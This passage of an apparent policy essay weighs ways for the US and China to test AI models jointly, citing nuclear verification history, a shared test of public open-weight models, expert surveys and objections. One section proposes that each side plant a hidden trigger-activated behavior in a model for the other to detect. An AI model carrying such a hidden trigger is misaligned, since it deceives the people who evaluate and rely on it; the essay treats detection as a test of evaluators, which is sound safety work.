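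In the 1990s, the United States accepted similar evidence from Russia for buildings that Americans could not enter, until American officials decided in 1999 that they needed to see the rooms. Parallel testing could break down in the same way if officials present it as a way to check on China. It works best for dangers that both governments already want to prevent, and both need to accept from the start that reports can be selective. They could reduce selective reporting by exchanging test plans before any results exist. If a Chinese team announced ten tests and later reported on seven, the Americans would at least know to ask about the other three.

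### A common test of public models

Running the same questions on the same open-weight model would provide better evidence at little extra risk. CAISSI, the American government's evaluator, has already assessed the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Chinese evaluators could test it too, and both could add an American open-weight model so that neither country's technology was the only one under examination. A comparison could proceed in three steps:

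1. Both teams download the model and compare digital fingerprints of the file, to confirm that they have identical weights.
2. Each team asks the shared questions using the same instructions, tools and grading rules.
3. Each team repeats the test using its own best methods and reports only the score.

The second step should produce nearly equal scores. Suppose each team asks 100 questions and the model gets about half of them right. If the two runs vary independently, the scores should differ by less than 14 percentage points 95 times in 100. The formula for this margin, where n is the number of questions, is:

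1.96 × √(2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / n)

With 600 questions the margin shrinks to about six points. The real margin would probably be smaller still, because both teams would ask the same questions. A larger gap would suggest that the teams had set up or graded the model differently, and they could look for the cause without discussing any secret method.

The third step measures how good each team is at elicitation. If the Americans raised the score from 50 to 70 percent and the Chinese raised it to 55, both would learn that the Americans had better methods, but the Chinese would not learn what those methods were. A team could also hold back to hide its skill. The comparison is therefore a fairly reliable check on basic competence, but less reliable for judging the best that either country's evaluators can do.

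Using a model that is already public also prevents developers from training the tested model on leaked questions, because both teams have already fingerprinted its file. The shared questions would be useless for testing later models, so the two countries would have to write new ones each time. In June 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union similarly calibrated their instruments by exchanging the yields of past explosions, which could no longer change.

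Choosing the questions is harder, because governments most want to know about weapons, and good questions about weapons can teach a reader which steps matter. The first shared set would therefore have to cover safer material, such as ordinary chemistry or finding software flaws that developers have already fixed. The results would show whether the two teams could measure the same ability in the same way, which they would need to know before trusting each other's results on anything more dangerous.

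### A joint exercise on a chosen model

The best precedent for a joint exercise is the 1988 experiment, which had a clear question to answer because Washington and Moscow disagreed over how to verify a treaty limit. An AI exercise held now would have no such dispute to settle, so it would mainly try out procedures, such as who controls the computer and who may read the answers.

The 1998 exercise at Snezhinsk, in which each side looked for the other's simulated nuclear explosion, suggests a way to make joint AI testing more informative. Each country could train an open-weight model to do something harmless but hidden, such as giving wrong answers about chess whenever a question contains a certain phrase. The other country's evaluators would then look for the hidden behavior.

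The host would know which behavior it had planted, so the exercise would have a correct answer, which most tests of a model's abilities lack. It would be informative if the visitors missed a fairly simple planted behavior, though finding it would not prove that they could find every dangerous behavior that developers had created by accident.

Testing in a third country might be easier than testing in the United States, because American law now restricts some Chinese visitors' access to the weapons laboratories, which employ many of the government's experts on nuclear weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute, for example, took part in the 2026 enclave trial, so it has some experience with tests in which the participants keep secrets from one another.

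The exercise would still give each country's intelligence service a chance to approach the other's evaluators, as the laboratory workshops of the 1990s did. It seems reasonable only after the two countries have compared scores on public models and found a particular question they cannot answer remotely.

### Unreleased models and a joint laboratory

Governments are unlikely to allow testing of unreleased models because it would reveal what each most wants to know about the other, which is what models it is about to have. In September 2026 the White House even tried for a time to delay Britain's access to new American models. During Xi's visit, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In November AsiaOne quoted Bessent's view that American developers need to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in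 cyberattacks. The administration therefore has little reason to show China how large that lead is.

Technology that hides the model and the test questions would reduce leaks, but that may not be enough to bring joint testing into routine use. The machines for checking weapon plutonium also protected secrets, yet they were never used routinely, partly because neither Washington nor Moscow had promised to submit any particular amount of plutonium for checking. The United States and China have made no promises about unreleased models either, so the testing technology would have no commitment to verify.

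The most ambitious proposal goes beyond testing. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a leading American developer with a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would put their AI investment into the new lab, which would train one base model and adapt it separately for each country. The two countries would share the computing power to run it about equally.

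They argue that this would remove the reason to race, because neither country could use a better model to dominate the other. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so models are easier to share than missiles. They reject a mere promise to share models, because a country could share an inferior one and keep a better one secret. They think a joint laboratory solves this problem as long as it remains the best in the world.

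That condition brings the problem back, because each government would need to know that the other was not running a better laboratory in secret, and a joint laboratory would not show what either was doing elsewhere. Its staff could also take what they learned home to a national project. Goldstein and Salib regard this kind of leak as an advantage, since they want both countries to advance together, but a government that still expected to compete would not. None of the three nuclear programs involved nearly this much sharing. Even in the work with Russia, American and Russian weapons scientists kept their laboratories and designs separate.

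### What experts think is feasible

Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, asked two groups to rate twelve possible subjects for official talks. One group consisted of seven former American officials who had taken part in dialogues with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other consisted of six people who work on AI safety or take part in unofficial talks. They scored each subject from one to five on its value in reducing serious risks and on the chance that governments could make progress on it.

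Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were more pessimistic about achieving it on nearly every subject. They rated only two subjects as more likely than not to lead to progress. One was nuclear risk, on which the Biden administration had already reached an agreement. The other was using new AI models to find and fix flaws in open-source software, which people in both countries use.

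When Kimmel combined value with feasibility, the leading subjects were AI help with chemical, biological, nuclear and similar weapons; biosecurity controls on models; misuse by groups outside government; and nuclear risk. The survey is small, and its participants were Kimmel's contacts and people they recommended. It is more useful as a record of what experienced negotiators worry about than as an estimate of how likely testing is to succeed.

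The subjects on which the two governments' interests agree most, such as keeping biological weapons from terrorists, are among those where sharing detailed tests is most dangerous. The governments could begin by comparing how they respond to alarming test results, without sharing the test questions. Kimmel recommends a similar progression for the talks in general, starting with easy exchanges of information and moving to closer technical and political cooperation.

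### Objections and replies

The risk that talks will drag on is a reason to choose joint work that does not require anyone to wait. Some critics expect China to talk for years and give up nothing, and Kimmel acknowledges that both governments may want talks mainly to look responsible or to put off binding rules. The United States would lose little if a common test of public models were delayed, because its own evaluators could keep testing as before. Delay would do much more harm if the United States had agreed to pause development during negotiations.

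Others doubt that any arrangement would survive a crisis. China suspended several official dialogues after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022. During the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon, the American defense secretary tried to use an emergency telephone line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency. The nuclear record offers only limited support for this approach, since years of friendly contact did not keep governments from ending programs. It better supports work that leaves something useful behind each time, such as a set of comparable scores.

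China might also use safety talks to seek better access to American chips. Sheehan says the United States should walk away if that is all Chinese officials want, because a government that improves safety only as a concession will not do it well. Kimmel cites an article in Chinese state media that makes the opposite complaint, accusing Washington of confusing AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. The complaint has some basis, since the Commerce Department tightened the chip rules three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. According to Huxiu, the American trade representative had kept export controls off the agenda in September, and China went ahead with the AI talks even though American agencies had just accused six Chinese companies of copying American models. Both governments have therefore kept the two subjects separate so far, though Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness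 in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips remains unresolved.

The two sides may use the same terms but have different aims. When Xi calls for AI that is "secure and controllable", his aims may include protecting Chinese industry and the state from foreign influence as well as protecting users. Kimmel thinks an agreement built on such terms would mean little. A common test partly avoids the problem, because the two teams have to agree on particular questions and what counts as a correct answer. They could disagree about what "safe" means and still agree on whether a model found a flaw in a piece of software.

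Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials value the talks for what Washington could learn about China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. A Chinese security official could cite the same benefit as a reason to refuse them. Starting with tests of public models reduces the risk of revealing vulnerabilities for both countries, because anyone can already examine those models.

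Even if Chinese researchers would soon discover a method for themselves, RAND argues that a lead of a few months could matter, especially if progress speeds up. British evaluators measured a gap of four to seven months on cyber tasks, so by that reasoning the United States could lose much of its lead by sharing one important method. This objection applies to sharing techniques that improve models, and much less to comparing scores or explaining how to contain a test.

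Congress may be the hardest audience to persuade. The concern in *Containment Breach*, the House committee report that criticized the Energy Department's research collaborations with China, applies most strongly to research whose results a partner can use directly, and least to a fixed set of harmless questions asked of a public model. Still, the laboratory exchanges of the 1990s collapsed without a proven leak, and officials later could not agree on a letter calling them mutually beneficial. The two governments could write down what each will show, what each expects to gain and which subjects are off limits before any testing starts. The American agencies could then give Congress their own assessment of the risks before they have a program to defend.
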